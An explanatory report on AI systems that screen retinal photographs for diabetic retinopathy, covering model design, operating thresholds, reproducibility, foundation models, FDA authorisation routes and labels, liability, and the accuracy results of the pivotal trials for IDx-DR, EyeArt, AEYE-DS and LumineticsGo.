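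Rare grades are a separate problem, because a model can achieve a low average loss even if it often misgrades them. Developers can give errors on these grades more weight, or use photographs of them more often in training. But repeating the same few proliferative photographs adds no new examples of how the disease can look. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on Messidor-2, balancing left one network's kappa at about 0.50 and lowered another's from 0.44 to 0.35. Their final model combined balanced and order-aware training but still graded only a third of the 35 proliferative photographs correctly.

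Gulshan and colleagues collected more photographs with disease, which was a better remedy. In their development set, 28.1% of images were referable, compared with 7.8% in a random sample from EyePACS clinics. They also trained the network to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether diabetic retinopathy was moderate or worse, instead of choosing among five grades.

### One result for two eyes

A screening service needs one answer per patient, and the simplest rule is to go by the worse eye. Under this rule, a model that wrongly flags 6.6% of healthy eyes will wrongly flag 1 − 0.934² = 12.8% of healthy people if its errors in a person's two eyes are unrelated. Errors in the two eyes probably tend to coincide, so the real figure would lie between 6.6% and 12.8%.

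Gulshan and colleagues at Google scored each photograph separately, while IDx-DR combines four photographs, two of each eye, into one result for the patient. The 93.4% specificity that Google reported at one threshold is therefore not directly comparable with the 90.7% from the IDx-DR trial.

### Choosing the operating threshold

The most likely grade is often the wrong basis for a referral. Suppose a model gives an eye a 50% chance of no DR, 15% of mild, 25% of moderate, 7% of severe and 3% of proliferative disease. The most likely grade is "no DR", but the chance of moderate or worse disease is 35%, so a screening service would probably refer the patient. Developers can add up the probabilities of the referable grades, as Sheng and colleagues did, or train the network to estimate the total directly. They then compare this total with a threshold to decide whether to refer the patient.

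If the score were a true probability p, the best threshold would follow from the costs of the two errors. Referral is the better choice when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), which means when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. But a model's scores are often not true probabilities, particularly after training on extra photographs of diseased eyes. So developers tend to choose a threshold that reaches a target sensitivity or specificity on a set of graded photographs.

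Gulshan and colleagues used their development images to choose two thresholds. One roughly matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of 98%, and the other aimed for a sensitivity of 97%. The table shows the results on their two test sets, counted by photograph rather than by patient. They published the counts for the first threshold, and those for the second can be calculated from the percentages.

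| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Referable cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 (683 referable of 8,788) | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% | 66 | 150 |
| EyePACS-1 | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% | 17 | 535 |
| Messidor-2 (254 referable of 1,745) | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% | 34 | 22 |
| Messidor-2 | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% | 10 | 91 |

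On EyePACS-1, the model detected 49 more referable photographs at the high-sensitivity threshold but also produced 385 more false alarms, about eight for every extra case. The share of flagged photographs that were referable fell from 80% to 55%.

A threshold that works on one set of photographs can fail badly on another. Sheng and colleagues chose a threshold that gave at least 95% sensitivity on APTOS validation images. At that threshold, their model detected 94% of referable cases in other APTOS images but only 43% in Messidor-2, where it missed an average of 262 out of 457. Its AUC on Messidor-2 was still 0.86, so it ranked the photographs fairly well and much of the problem was the threshold. The model was trained on only about 2,600 photographs, so this may be an extreme case. Even so, a service adopting a system would be wise to check the threshold on its own patients first.

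### Google's 2016 model

Before 2016, much of the research on automated grading relied on features that experts specified by hand. Gulshan and colleagues list two earlier results on Messidor-2. One system found 96.8% of referable cases with a specificity of 59.4%, and the other found 93.8% with a specificity of 72.2%. Their own network found 96.1% with a specificity of 93.9%. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 6%, compared with 41% and 28% for the earlier systems, and differences in the reference standards are unlikely to explain that drop.

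The researchers used 128,175 photographs from EyePACS and three eye hospitals in India. Fifty-four American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded them between May and December 2015, giving each image three to seven grades. The median grader assessed 2,021 images and the busiest 62,508. The network produced separate outputs for moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy (DR), severe or worse DR, macular oedema and image quality. An image counted as referable if it showed moderate or worse DR, macular oedema, or both.

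The first test set, EyePACS-1, was a random sample of 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients, taken with various cameras at EyePACS clinics in 2015. The second was Messidor-2, which covers 874 patients from three French hospitals. Eight ophthalmologists graded every image in the first set and seven graded every image in the second, and the majority grade was taken as correct. The model's AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

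These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the referable images in EyePACS-1, and Google's later study showed that a majority vote can miss subtle disease. The main results also leave out 1,158 EyePACS-1 photographs that were not fully gradable. When the researchers included these and counted them as images to refer, specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, which is probably closer to what a clinic would see.

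Gulshan and colleagues also tested how much data the method needed and found that performance levelled off at around 60,000 training images. Extra grades per training image made no difference, but using one grade per tuning image instead of an average of 4.5 lowered specificity at 97% sensitivity by 36% in relative terms. A developer who can get only a few careful grades would therefore do better to use them for the images on which performance is measured.

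### Reproducing the result from public data

Google released neither its code nor its training images, so Voets and colleagues rebuilt the method with the Kaggle images. After Google published more of its settings, they retrained the model, and its AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.951 on Kaggle images and from 0.80 to 0.853 on Messidor-2. At its high-sensitivity threshold, the retrained model detected 81.8% of referable cases in Messidor-2 and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the other images. Google's model had detected 96.1% and wrongly flagged 6.1%.

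Part of the gap on Messidor-2 probably comes from the labels. Voets and colleagues had one grade per patient, taken from the worse eye, so correctly judging an eye healthy counted as a miss if the other eye had disease. In private correspondence with them, Google's researchers said they thought the training data mattered more. A model trained on one collection can fit its cameras and patients too closely, and in Google's experiments this had changed the AUC by about 10%.

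Neither explanation accounts for the smaller gap on the Kaggle images, which came from the same collection as the training set. That gap is more likely to exist because each image was graded only once.

The lower result does not refute Google's. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a deep learning system found 97% of referable DR in Thai screening photographs, while human graders found 74%. Its specificity was 96%, against 98% for the graders. Men and colleagues' models also did well on Messidor-2 after training on public photographs. But Voets and colleagues did show that the published description was not enough to rebuild Google's model. A hospital cannot assume that a network of the same design, trained on whatever photographs are available, will perform as well as the original.

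### Separate lesion detectors

Google's network assesses the disease directly from the image's pixels, a design known as end-to-end. IDx-DR first looks for individual lesions, with separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and other signs. Most of these detectors are convolutional networks. Its developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A second program, trained separately, combines their outputs into one result for the patient.

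Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this makes the system more robust because the detectors partly overlap, so a small disturbance in the image should be less likely to change the result. They also expect less racial bias, because the lesions are the same in every ethnic group. The first argument is plausible for small, local disturbances, because if the software misses a faint haemorrhage, an exudate elsewhere may still lead to a referral. But blur or glare can affect all the detectors at once. A lesion detector can also make systematic mistakes. Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that theirs mistakes the shiny retinal surface of younger people for exudates, which would explain why the system's specificity was higher in patients over 65.

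There is little direct evidence for the claim of robustness. Abràmoff and colleagues cite a single study of small image disturbances, and their trial, which the manufacturer funded, did not include an end-to-end network for comparison. An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, compared with 87.2% for the system in the trial. This drop doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't prove that the design is fragile either, because the trial used a stricter reference standard and the photographs were taken by clinic staff with four hours of training.

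Results on the Kaggle photographs don't settle the comparison between systems based on lesion features and end-to-end networks. *Automated feature-based grading and progression analysis of diabetic retinopathy* reports a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 75.5% for a feature-based system. The end-to-end network of Voets and colleagues had 90.6% and 84.7%. The feature-based system missed less disease but raised more false alarms, and the two groups used different selections of images. A fair test would apply the same blur, glare and colour changes to the same photographs and count how often each system changes its answer.

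Separate lesion detectors have a clearer advantage when the software makes an error, because developers can check which lesion it reported. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly which features their network uses.

### Retinal foundation models

Expert grades are expensive, but hospitals have millions of ungraded photographs. A foundation model learns from these first, and developers then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller number of graded images. The best-known retinal example is RETFound. During its training, a program hides parts of each image and the model learns to reconstruct them, which requires no labels. RETFound was trained on about 1.6 million retinal images, according to *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026). *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent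 Spaces* (2026) reports that the version for colour photographs used 904,170. Later models include PRETI, which also uses the patient's age and sex, and FLAIR, which learned from 288,307 photographs paired with written descriptions of the condition.

RETFound can't grade diabetic retinopathy until someone trains it to. *VOLMO* (2026) compares an eye-disease model of the same name with RETFound on 14 tasks, each of which required training RETFound separately.

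Pretraining on retinal images gives only a small measured gain over pretraining on everyday objects, although in principle it should give a better start. When Isztl and colleagues retrained every layer of each model, the best version of RETFound graded 71.2% of DR images correctly. SwinV2-tiny, which was pretrained on ImageNet and is one-eleventh the size, graded 69.6% correctly and scored very slightly higher when each grade had equal weight. Both percentages come from validation images in the same collection as the training data, so they do not show which model would perform better in a new clinic.

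A wider comparison published in September 2026 was less favourable to the retinal models. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on DR and glaucoma using ten public datasets. They left the image models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their output. They asked multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text, a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows averages for referable DR. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of images that have the disease, so lower is better.

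| Type of model | Examples | How the researchers used it | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image model | DINOv3 | Simple classifier added | 0.850 | 0.19 |
| Retinal image model | RETFound | Simple classifier added | 0.697 | 0.23 |
| General image–text model | CLIP, SigLIP2 | Simple classifier added | 0.853 | 0.19 |
| Retinal image–text model | FLAIR, RET-CLIP | Simple classifier added | 0.770 | 0.18 |
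| General multimodal language model | Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 | Yes-or-no question | 0.651 | 0.43 |
| Medical multimodal language model | MedGemma | Yes-or-no question | 0.844 | 0.21 |

The general image models beat the retinal ones by a wide margin. Across all tasks, the gap was largest on a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs, where the average AUC was 0.754 for general models and 0.592 for retinal ones. Leaving the models unchanged may put RETFound at a disadvantage, since it came first in Isztl and colleagues' comparison, where training could adjust every layer. Even so, a clinic with few graded photographs has no strong reason to expect a retinal foundation model to outperform a general one.

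### General multimodal models

Among the multimodal language models, medical training mattered more than size. Across all tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had an average AUC of 0.648, while MedGemma, its medical counterpart of the same size, averaged 0.777. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma did no better on average than the 4-billion-parameter version.

Restrepo and colleagues also gave the multimodal models extra training on Brazilian fundus photographs. On other images from the same datasets, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the AUC rose by only 0.004. This means the models barely improved at distinguishing diseased eyes from healthy ones, and the accuracy gain came mostly from converting their scores into a yes or no more accurately.

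Networks trained specifically for DR still do much better than general image models on at least one shared benchmark, Messidor-2. The general models that Restrepo and colleagues tested in *FOCUS* had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with the 0.979 that Men and colleagues reached for moderate or worse DR. But *FOCUS* covered only open models, so its results do not show how well the leading proprietary ones read fundus photographs.

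## How did the FDA come to authorise screening without a specialist?

On 11 April 2018 the FDA allowed IDx, a company in Iowa, to sell IDx-DR to clinics where nobody is trained to read a retinal photograph. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The decision also created a legal category for such software, which the FDA has since used to clear newer versions of IDx-DR and three competing products: EyeArt, AEYE-DS and, in July 2026, iPredict-DR.

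### A new type of device

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only meet general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review. A device unlike any already on the market falls into class III automatically, even if its risks are modest. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer ask for a lower class. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) describes De Novo as a route for novel devices with limited risk.

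IDx applied for authorisation of IDx-DR on 12 January 2018. The FDA had designated it a "Breakthrough Device", which entitled it to a faster review, according to the University of Iowa (2018). The FDA authorised the device 89 days after IDx applied. It placed the device in class II under a new regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, but did not publish the final order until January 2022 (*Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device*, 2022).

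US federal regulations define the new device type as prescription software with "an adaptive algorithm to evaluate ophthalmic images for diagnostic screening". Neither this definition nor the special controls mention autonomy. IDx-DR can work without a specialist because the FDA accepted evidence from primary care clinics, where newly trained staff took the photographs and the software alone produced the result.

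The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the agency considered screening without a specialist safe. The camera is an ordinary one, so the main danger is a missed case. The FDA reasoned that DR progresses slowly, so the next screening could still find it. Patients should also keep seeing an eye care professional about other eye diseases, and that professional would find some of the missed cases. A false alarm would lead to an eye examination that patients should have every year anyway.

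Two of these arguments assume that patients attend the yearly examination, but the software is most useful for the roughly one-third of Americans with diagnosed diabetes who don't. For them, the next software screening may be the only chance to catch a case that the last one missed. The argument from slow progression is stronger, because IDx-DR missed none of the more advanced retinopathy in its trial, but it still depends on the patient returning for the next test.

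### The six special controls

Every later product of this type must meet the same special controls, which Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* reproduces in full. The examples below show how manufacturers have met some of them.

1. **Software documentation.** The manufacturer must describe the algorithm fully, analyse the hazards, and plan for component failures and operator errors that could lead to a wrong report. It must explain how the camera affects performance and set minimum specifications. IDx-DR needs images of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The manufacturer also needs a process for finding and managing cybersecurity weaknesses.
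2. **Clinical data.** The manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each condition the software reports, under the expected conditions of use and with confidence intervals. It can't treat a patient's two eyes as independent without good reason. It must also measure how far results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx had 24 people photographed ten times each by three operators using two cameras, and 23 of them got the same answer every time.
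3. **Training.** The manufacturer must provide a programme that teaches staff to take and process good photographs. For iPredict-DR, the FDA (2026) summary describes at most half an hour of self-training, compared with four hours of training in the IDx-DR trial.
4. **Human factors testing.** The manufacturer must test how the training affects what users can do. IDx's target was for people with no experience of the camera to obtain four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients.
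5. **A protocol for changes.** The manufacturer must define how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
6. **Labelling.** The label must explain how to obtain good images, what the software reports, and how image quality and user training affect its performance. It must warn users not to screen for other diseases, and that the device gives only a screening diagnosis and does not treat the disease. It must also stress follow-up care and summarise the clinical results and the patients tested.

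The special controls set no minimum accuracy, and the regulation does not contain the targets that IDx had to meet in its trial. The FDA therefore has to judge whether each new product's results are good enough.

### Clearance by comparison

BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time that the De Novo decision on IDx-DR allowed later products to use the 510(k) route. Under this route, a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

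Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt, started its trial before there was a predicate and designed it for a De Novo application. By 2020 it could use IDx-DR as the predicate. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, Eyenuk narrowed its analysis to match the intended patients more closely, leaving out people enrolled at retina clinics and those with a recorded history of DR, among others. The FDA found EyeArt substantially equivalent to IDx-DR even though EyeArt has a second output, for vision-threatening DR, that IDx-DR lacks.

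The 510(k) route is legally simpler than De Novo but has not been faster for these products. The FDA took 106 days to clear AEYE-DS in 2024, according to *K240058 AEYE-DS*, and 269 days to clear IDx-DR v2.3, according to *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3*. The De Novo review took 89 days, though it had the advantage of breakthrough status. The main benefit of the 510(k) route is that the FDA no longer has to decide whether this type of device should be on the market.

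Products judged equivalent may also differ in accuracy. The FDA compared iPredict-DR with IDx-DR on their intended use, technology and clinical evidence, but the two products were tested in separate trials with different patients and cameras, so the results can't be used to determine which would miss fewer cases in the same clinic.

The FDA lists these devices under the product code PIB. The table shows the eight decisions listed by August 2026. All eight are for adults with diagnosed diabetes, and the minimum age in their trials was 22. The one-photograph figures for AEYE-DS come from Glance (2024), a trade publication, and AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026). In the table, VTDR means vision-threatening DR.

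| Date | Product and version | Permitted cameras | Photographs per eye | Target | Minimum age | People excluded by an earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2018 | IDx-DR v2.0 (De Novo) | Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |
| 3 August 2020 | EyeArt v2.1.0 | Canon CR-2 AF, CR-2 Plus AF | 2 | mtmDR and VTDR | 22 | More-than-mild DR |
| 10 June 2021 | IDx-DR, analysis software v2.1.1 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |
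| 17 June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |
| 10 November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 | 1 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |
| 16 June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | Canon CR-2 AF, CR-2 Plus AF; Topcon NW400 | 2 | mtmDR and VTDR | 22 | Any DR |
| 23 April 2024 | AEYE-DS, handheld camera added | Topcon NW400; Optomed Aurora | 1 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |
| 2 July 2026 | iPredict-DR v4.0 | iCare DRSPlus | 2 | mtmDR | 22 | Any DR |

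IDx has since become Digital Diagnostics. The FDA records above use IDx-DR, the old name of LumineticsCore.

### What the labels leave out

The current labels exclude anyone already diagnosed with DR, even a mild case. Under these labels, a patient flagged by the software can return to autonomous screening the next year only if a specialist finds no DR. Because the exclusion depends on diagnosis, people with undiagnosed DR, whom the software is meant to find, remain eligible.

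EyeArt's first label excluded only people diagnosed with more-than-mild DR, so it covered patients with known mild disease. The version the FDA (2023) cleared three years later excludes those patients too. The FDA's summary presents the extra camera as the main difference between the two labels, but the new wording matters more for people with mild DR.

IDx-DR's labelling is also limited to stable patients without visual symptoms, according to the FDA's decision summary, although the one-sentence indication does not mention symptoms. Someone with blurred vision or new floaters needs an eye examination even if the software finds no DR. Eyenuk's study for the 2023 clearance also excluded people with persistent visual impairment and people who had previously had retinal laser treatment or injections into the eye, so it provides no evidence about how well EyeArt works for them.

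None of the US labels covers other eye diseases. The IDx-DR label warns specifically about glaucoma, damage to the optic nerve that is often linked to high pressure in the eye, because people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it. A negative result means only that the software did not detect more-than-mild DR. A patient who thinks it means their eyes are healthy may skip the examination that would have found another disease.

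Because of the camera restriction, a clinic can't simply connect the software to the retinal camera it already owns. This adds to the cost, but it guards against applying a threshold to photographs it doesn't suit. AEYE-DS is the only one of the four products cleared for a handheld camera, which makes it easier to screen people outside a clinic.

If IDx-DR gives no result, its label tells clinicians to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye care provider. If the software still gives no result after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have a cataract or vision-threatening DR. iPredict-DR's report itself recommends referral when the photographs are too poor to analyse.

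### Changing the software after clearance

Manufacturers change these products by releasing new versions, although the word "adaptive" in the regulation could suggest software that keeps learning from each new patient. The protocol required by the special controls sets how large a change must be to need a new 510(k). The public summaries do not include this cut-off, so outsiders cannot check which changes a company may make without a new 510(k).

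The FDA has accepted much less evidence for some changes than for others. The 2021 version of IDx-DR added step-by-step on-screen instructions, a training mode and other changes to how clinics use the software. Digital Diagnostics tested the software and its usability but submitted no new clinical data, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics.

For version 2.3, the company replaced the part of the software that decides whether a photograph is good enough to analyse. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a test of the change on photographs from the original trial. The new version could analyse the first set of photographs for 552 of 850 participants, up from 533 with the old version. After retakes and eye drops, it gave a result for 809, down from 819. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, and the FDA judged the two versions equivalent.

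Testing new software on old photographs is cheap and allows a direct comparison, but this retest can't fully show how version 2.3 would perform with a patient in front of the camera. During the trial, the old quality check prompted operators to retake some photographs. The new check would sometimes have given a different result, and the operators would then have taken different photographs.

Adding a new camera to a screening system required studies with new patients. To add the Topcon NW400 to EyeArt, Eyenuk enrolled 246 people at six sites. To add the handheld Aurora to AEYE-DS, AEYE Health submitted two studies, with 317 and 362 participants, according to the FDA (2024). Giving priority to testing new cameras is sensible, since a new camera changes every image the software receives.

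Some changes seem to reach clinics without a new clearance. In 2021, the FDA cleared version 3.2.0 of the program that IDx-DR's operators see, but the next application describes an update from version 3.3.0. If both numbers are right, the company released at least one version between that clearance and the next application under its own procedures. This can be legal, because only changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new application.

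Since late 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another 510(k) if it follows the plan. The FDA records for the clearances of EyeArt in 2023 and AEYE-DS in 2024 show no such plan.

### Monitoring after clearance

Manufacturers must run a quality system, investigate and correct faults, and document design changes. They must also report to the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that could do so. The special controls do not require them to keep measuring sensitivity in clinics after clearance.

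This is a serious gap for autonomous screening, because nobody reads the photographs that the software clears. If a doctor finds DR a year later, someone may have to go back to the photographs to tell whether the disease was already visible. Even then, the clinic may not think of the miss as a device fault.

In May 2026 the FDA's *TPLC* page, which tracks these devices after clearance, listed one adverse-event report, from 2025. It recorded raised pressure in the eye and glaucoma, a disease the devices are not labelled to detect. The entry does not establish that the software caused harm. Having only one report is also weak evidence of safety, because the reporting system is poorly suited to finding missed DR. A better check would be for specialists to grade a random sample of photographs from patients the software cleared, as English triage services can do.

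### Who is responsible for a wrong result?

FDA clearance does not settle who pays if the software misses a case and the patient loses sight. In its 2026 letter to the maker of iPredict-DR, the agency said that its device centre does not evaluate liability warranties in contracts. To decide who pays, a US court would have to apply the ordinary law on medical negligence and defective products.

The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for harm caused directly by a system failure or misdiagnosis, and carry insurance for it. Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts this responsibility for its product. There is a good case for the AMA's position, because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't spot the software's mistake, and the developer chose the training data and the operating threshold.

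The clinic still has duties. Under the IDx-DR label, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral. A clinic that uses the wrong camera, tests a patient with visual symptoms or fails to pass on a positive result would find it much harder to blame the developer. Responsibility is less clear when several things go wrong, for example when the software misses a case and the clinic then forgets to invite the patient back.

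### Payment and professional standards

Doctors in the United States bill insurers using codes that the American Medical Association maintains. Since 2021, code 92229 has covered retinal imaging with autonomous analysis and a report at the point of care. The charge is the same for one eye or both. Two other codes, 92227 and 92228, cover photographs that staff or physicians read remotely. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, at first let its regional contractors set the price of 92229, then set a national rate from 2022. That rate doesn't include payment for a physician's interpretation, because the software interprets the images.

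The billing code gave primary care clinics a way to recover the cost of the camera, the software and staff time. But it covers only the test, so a clinic earns the same fee whether or not a flagged patient reaches a specialist.

The American Diabetes Association addresses that next step in its annual *Standards of Care*. It accepts FDA-authorised AI as a screening method if the programme can refer patients promptly for a full eye examination. It advises against using AI for people with known retinopathy, earlier treatment for it or symptoms of visual impairment. This advice largely matches the FDA labels.

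### The European route

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a medical device. For software of this kind, a private organisation called a notified body checks the evidence, as the FDA does in the United States. IDx-DR had a CE mark in 2013, five years before the FDA's decision. The EU has since tightened its rules. Manufacturers of devices in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, must now plan how they will collect clinical data after launch and update a safety report at least once a year.

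EyeArt is approved for wider use in Europe than in the United States. Its European class IIb approval covers age-related macular degeneration and glaucoma as well as DR, according to Ophthalmology Breaking News' *Eyenuk Secures FDA Clearance for Additional Camera in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Under the FDA label, an American clinic can use EyeArt to screen only for DR and the macular oedema that comes with it.

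## What did the trials behind the FDA authorisations show?

In their main trials, the three longest-established products (IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS) flagged 87% to 96% of the people or eyes with more-than-mild DR and cleared 85% to 94% of the others. A version of IDx-DR for a cheaper handheld camera flagged about 80% of those with more-than-mild DR. That version is not among the FDA decisions listed by August 2026, but its trial helps explain the results of the other trials.

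### How the researchers ran the trials

In every trial, an operator at the clinic took ordinary photographs and submitted them to the software. A certified photographer then dilated the participant's pupils and took wide-field stereo photographs, which a reading centre graded without knowing the software's result. In the IDx-DR, AEYE-DS and handheld trials, the photographer also took OCT scans.

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people for the IDx-DR trial at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. All were adults with diabetes who had no visual symptoms and had not previously been diagnosed with DR. Of the 892 who completed the procedures, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading centre.

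Partway through the trial, the investigators switched to recruiting people at higher risk, to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. Most of these people had an HbA1c above 9%, meaning their blood sugar had been high for months. The higher-risk recruits made up 319 of the 819 people analysed and 101 of the 198 with more-than-mild DR. That is a prevalence of 32%, compared with 19% among the people recruited in the ordinary way. Prevalence in a primary care clinic is therefore likely to be closer to 19% than to the trial's overall 24%.

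Recruiting people at higher risk can also distort specificity, so the researchers adjusted for it. The software correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 people without the condition, a specificity of 89.5%, and the adjustment raised this to the published 90.7%.

*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (Ipp and colleagues, 2021) reports EyeArt's results for 893 people from 15 primary care and eye care centres. Each eye was counted separately, and the main figures come from photographs taken without dilating eye drops. Eyenuk's FDA application used a narrower group of 655 people from the same trial. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the company left out 122 people enrolled at retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of DR, 24 who were under 22, and 45 who were ineligible or did not finish.

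In August 2026, AEYE Health published results from three studies in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). None of the studies selected people at higher risk. AEYE-1 used a Topcon tabletop camera, and AEYE-2 and AEYE-3 used the handheld Aurora. Fewer than 900 different people took part. The figure of over 1,200 patients in the paper's title counts 317 people twice, because they were photographed in AEYE-1 and again in AEYE-2.

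The fourth trial tested LumineticsGo, the IDx-DR algorithm adapted for a handheld camera called the RetinaVue 700. This camera takes one photograph of each eye, with less contrast and a narrower view than the Topcon. The trial enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites, where staff had two hours of training (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*).

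The trials also had different targets. AEYE-1's targets were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. EyeArt's were 90% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*.

The IDx-DR trial had a sensitivity target of 85%, but its statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The estimate was 87.2%, with a confidence interval extending down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The handheld trial used the same 75% threshold, and its lower confidence bound, calculated per eye, was 75.1%.

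### The results side by side

The table gives results for more-than-mild DR as graded from photographs, except in the LumineticsGo rows, where the reference standard also includes OCT. The AEYE-DS case counts can be worked out from the percentages that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published. The second EyeArt row adds up the four groups in the FDA summary, which has no combined confidence interval. The brackets in the LumineticsGo rows contain one-sided lower bounds.

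| Trial | Counted by | With the condition | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) | Needed dilation | Left out of the accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Person | 198 of 819 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 23.6% | 73 of 892 people |
| EyeArt, published analysis | Eye | – | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) | None used for these figures | 49 of 942 people, then 12.6% of graded eyes |
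| EyeArt, FDA analysis | Eye | 178 of 1,246 | 94.4% | 86.3% | – | 287 of 942 people, then 35 graded eyes |
| AEYE-1, tabletop | Person | 57 of 462 | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) | 12% | 55 of 517 people |
| AEYE-2, handheld | Person | 37 of 287 | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) | 10% | 30 of 317 people |
| AEYE-3, handheld | Person | 40 of 331 | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) | 10% | 31 of 362 people |
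| LumineticsGo, handheld | Person | 221 of 567 | 81.5% (76.9 or more) | 82.2% (78.4 or more) | – | 52 of 619 people |
| LumineticsGo, handheld | Eye | 311 of 1,073 | 79.6% (75.1 or more) | 88.4% (86.1 or more) | 15.5% | 165 of 1,238 eyes |

### What the systems missed

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild DR, including everyone at level 43 or above, 16 of whom had proliferative disease. AEYE-DS missed four people in AEYE-1 and three in each of the handheld studies, but also flagged everyone at level 43 or above.

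EyeArt missed 10 of the 178 eyes with more-than-mild DR in the FDA analysis. Its separate output for vision-threatening DR missed 3 of 41 eyes, although the software may still have flagged those 3 for more-than-mild DR. Only 38 of the 125 eyes that this second output flagged had vision-threatening DR, so a positive result is not necessarily an emergency.

IDx-DR's accuracy for macular oedema is harder to assess because the main result relied on photographs to define the condition. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 participants, and the reading centre's graders had recognised only six of these cases from their stereo photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 (84%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 97%). It gives one result per patient and may have flagged some of these people because of haemorrhages or other lesions, so this doesn't show that it detects swelling better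 than expert graders do.

Adding OCT findings to the reference standard lowered IDx-DR's sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. The software detected vision-threatening disease in 37 of the 38 people who had it by the photographic standard, and in 47 of 51 when OCT was included. OCT had a similar effect in AEYE-3. The FDA summary lists a sensitivity of 90% (77–96%) with OCT, while Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report only the photographic figure of 93%. One extra missed case would be enough to explain the difference.

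The handheld LumineticsGo system missed more serious disease. It gave a negative result for 14 (23%) of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening DR. One of the 14 had proliferative disease at level 61, and another was at level 60, which here meant scars from earlier laser treatment. The other 12 had macular oedema with at most mild retinopathy. None of the 14 eyes had symptoms of vision loss, and Abràmoff and colleagues judged that none needed immediate injections. Some of the patients may still have been referred because of their other eye.

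When the reading centre's graders looked at only the handheld photographs, they missed the 14 eyes the software had missed and nine more. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the software's misses mainly to lesions outside the frame. That may be true of the two eyes with advanced retinopathy, but it is less convincing for the 12 with macular oedema, because the macula should be in the picture. The software more likely missed these because a flat photograph doesn't show swelling unless there are exudates or other visible signs.

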